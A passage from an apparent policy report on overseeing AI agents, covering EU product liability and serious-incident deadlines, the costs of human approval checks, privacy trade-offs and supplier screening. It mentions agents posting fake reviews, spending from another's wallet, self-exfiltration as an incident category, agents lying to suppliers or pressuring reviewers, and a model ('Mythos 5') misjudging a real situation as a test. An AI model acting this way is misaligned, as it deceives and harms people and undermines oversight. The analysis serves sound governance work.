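The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, explicitly treats software as a product. People injured by defective software will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence. The directive also covers damaged property but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help a rival shop that lost customers to the fake reviews.

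### Reports after an incident

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets deadlines for the initial report, counted from when the company learns of its model's involvement:

| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying itself out | 5 days |
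| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the duty in the Act applies to developers whether or not they sign. The European Commission was due to gain the power to enforce that duty in August 2026.

These deadlines start only when the company knows what happened. OpenAI took 91 days to find the payment from somebody else's wallet. A fee in worthless test tokens probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, and neither would 150 fake reviews. The duty is designed for serious harm, and a pattern of small payments may not cause serious harm until late in a plan.

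Chan and colleagues propose a wider system in which anyone who deals with an agent, including other agents, could report a problem. They would combine it with ways of reversing an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour as less mature. A bank may be able to reverse a payment to a fake reviewer, but shoppers who relied on the review have already bought the product.

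### What the checks cost

Requiring people to approve more decisions can weaken oversight. Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions have little time for each, so their approval may become a "rubber stamp". Suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, of which five are improper. A reviewer who gets all 100 and catches one in ten of the improper requests will stop an average of 0.5 a day. Now suppose a filter passes on only the ten riskiest requests, including three of the improper ones. If the reviewer then catches nine in ten of the improper requests they see, they will stop an average of 2.7 a day, although two improper requests a day will never reach them.

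Waiting for approval also delays useful work. If the office program needs a $25 part for the heater on Friday evening and the owner doesn't answer until Monday, the building is cold all weekend. The owner can avoid the delay by signing conditions in advance, but only for purchases he or she has anticipated.

The loss of privacy is harder to avoid. Chan and colleagues say that linking agents to their users could discourage whistleblowers and expose people to harassment. A leaked record could also show attackers which agents are worth targeting. AP2 limits this loss by requiring agents to reveal only the conditions that each checker needs, but then no single checker can see what 450 payments have in common. Letting an auditor combine the records after a complaint might be a reasonable compromise, but someone would have to keep those records.

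A large retailer can afford engineers to handle several identity and payment systems, but a small shop or a volunteer who hosts an old wiki probably can't. According to AP2's own documentation, a patchwork of separate payment systems would be a barrier for small and medium-sized merchants. A common standard would lower the cost, though someone would have to install and maintain it. Chan and colleagues recommend limited trials and would still let agents without IDs use services, though a payment service might accept fewer requests from them.

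Coverage also differs between countries. Even if suppliers with 90% of a market check their customers, a buyer who compares suppliers can choose one that doesn't. Countries with stricter rules can also lose honest customers to countries with looser ones. However, Chan and colleagues note that some controls, such as human oversight and ways to reverse an agent's actions, help an operator even if few others adopt them.

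### Why a supplier's check can still work

People who favour these checks reply that a supplier's check works whatever the agent intends. When Mythos 5 wrongly concluded that a real maintainer was part of a test, its judgement stopped being a safeguard. A DNA supplier's check doesn't depend on that judgement, because a dangerous sequence is dangerous whether the customer is confused, malicious or trying to help. The check also applies to human customers, so it is still useful if AI agents turn out to be less dangerous than some people fear.

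The case for supplier checks is strongest when the item is itself dangerous and few firms can supply it. It is weaker for computing power, which has many lawful uses, and weakest for everyday goods and services. An agent can also lie to a supplier about its reasons or put pressure on the employee who reviews the order, so the supplier needs evidence from someone other than the customer. In the shop example, a photographer hired to take a picture of a kettle has nothing to screen for, which leaves the owner and the review site to check whether the reviewers bought the product.
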